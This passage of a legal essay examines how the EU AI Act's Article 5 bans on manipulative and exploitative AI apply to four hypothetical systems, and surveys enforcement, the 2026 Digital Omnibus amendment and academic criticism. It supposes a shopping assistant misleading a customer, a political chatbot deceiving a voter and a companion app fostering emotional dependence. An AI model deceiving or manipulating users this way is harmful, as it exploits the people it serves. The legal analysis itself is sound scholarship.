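The smoking coach looks like lawful persuasion, at least if its user knew what it would do. The shopping assistant might mislead its customer about kettles, but paying slightly too much for a kettle is not a significant harm. Ordinary consumer law, which does not require significant harm, suits that case better. The political chatbot could deceive a voter without causing her any physical, psychological or financial harm, the main kinds that the guidelines recognise. The guidelines also mention wider harms to society, but mostly as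 accompanying harm to individuals.

Only the companion clearly risks falling under the ban. Half an hour of lost sleep would not be enough, but recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, and the guidelines cite emotional dependence on a companion app as one way serious psychological harm could arise. In all four cases, the result depends more on the harm threshold than on resistance. Someone firmly under a company's control has no case under Article 5 if what the company got her to do wasn't harmful enough.

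### Enforcement and criticism up to late 2026

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. National market surveillance authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the European Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, though, and it acknowledges that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice.

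In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment adds two prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, which concern AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion. Its changes to supervision and enforcement may matter more for manipulation. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that it clarifies the supervisory role of the EU's AI Office and expands the office's enforcement powers, while national authorities keep part of the work.

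Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, argues that EU law relies on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will, and that the ban therefore misses a wide range of manipulative practices. Her argument has some support in the ban's wording, which requires authorities to compare what a person did with what they would otherwise have decided. This treats the person as having had a settled decision that the system then disturbed, but many people have no such decision. Saghai had the same difficulty with customers who don't mind what they have for lunch. The problem is more serious when a recommender system gradually gives someone a taste for conspiracy videos.

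But *Compass Banca* has weakened the charge, since the benchmark the guidelines borrow no longer excludes biases. The recital also explicitly covers people who see what is happening and still can't resist. The narrow list of vulnerabilities and the high threshold for harm seem to leave out more manipulation than any belief in rational consumers does. Lawmakers could have chosen both limits to avoid banning ordinary advertising, even if they thought people were very irrational.

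Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (forthcoming, 2027), argue that the Act's approach to time, intention and relationships suits companion chatbots badly. Their complaint about intention is the weakest, because both bans can apply on the basis of effect alone. Their point about relationships is stronger. They describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop through months of conversation and which nobody could have listed in advance. A user might be able to ignore her companion's pleading when she installs the app but unable to a year later. The second ban doesn't protect her, because she belongs to no listed group. Under the first, an authority could examine her as an individual, but it would have to judge her current ability to resist, which a year of using the companion has already changed.
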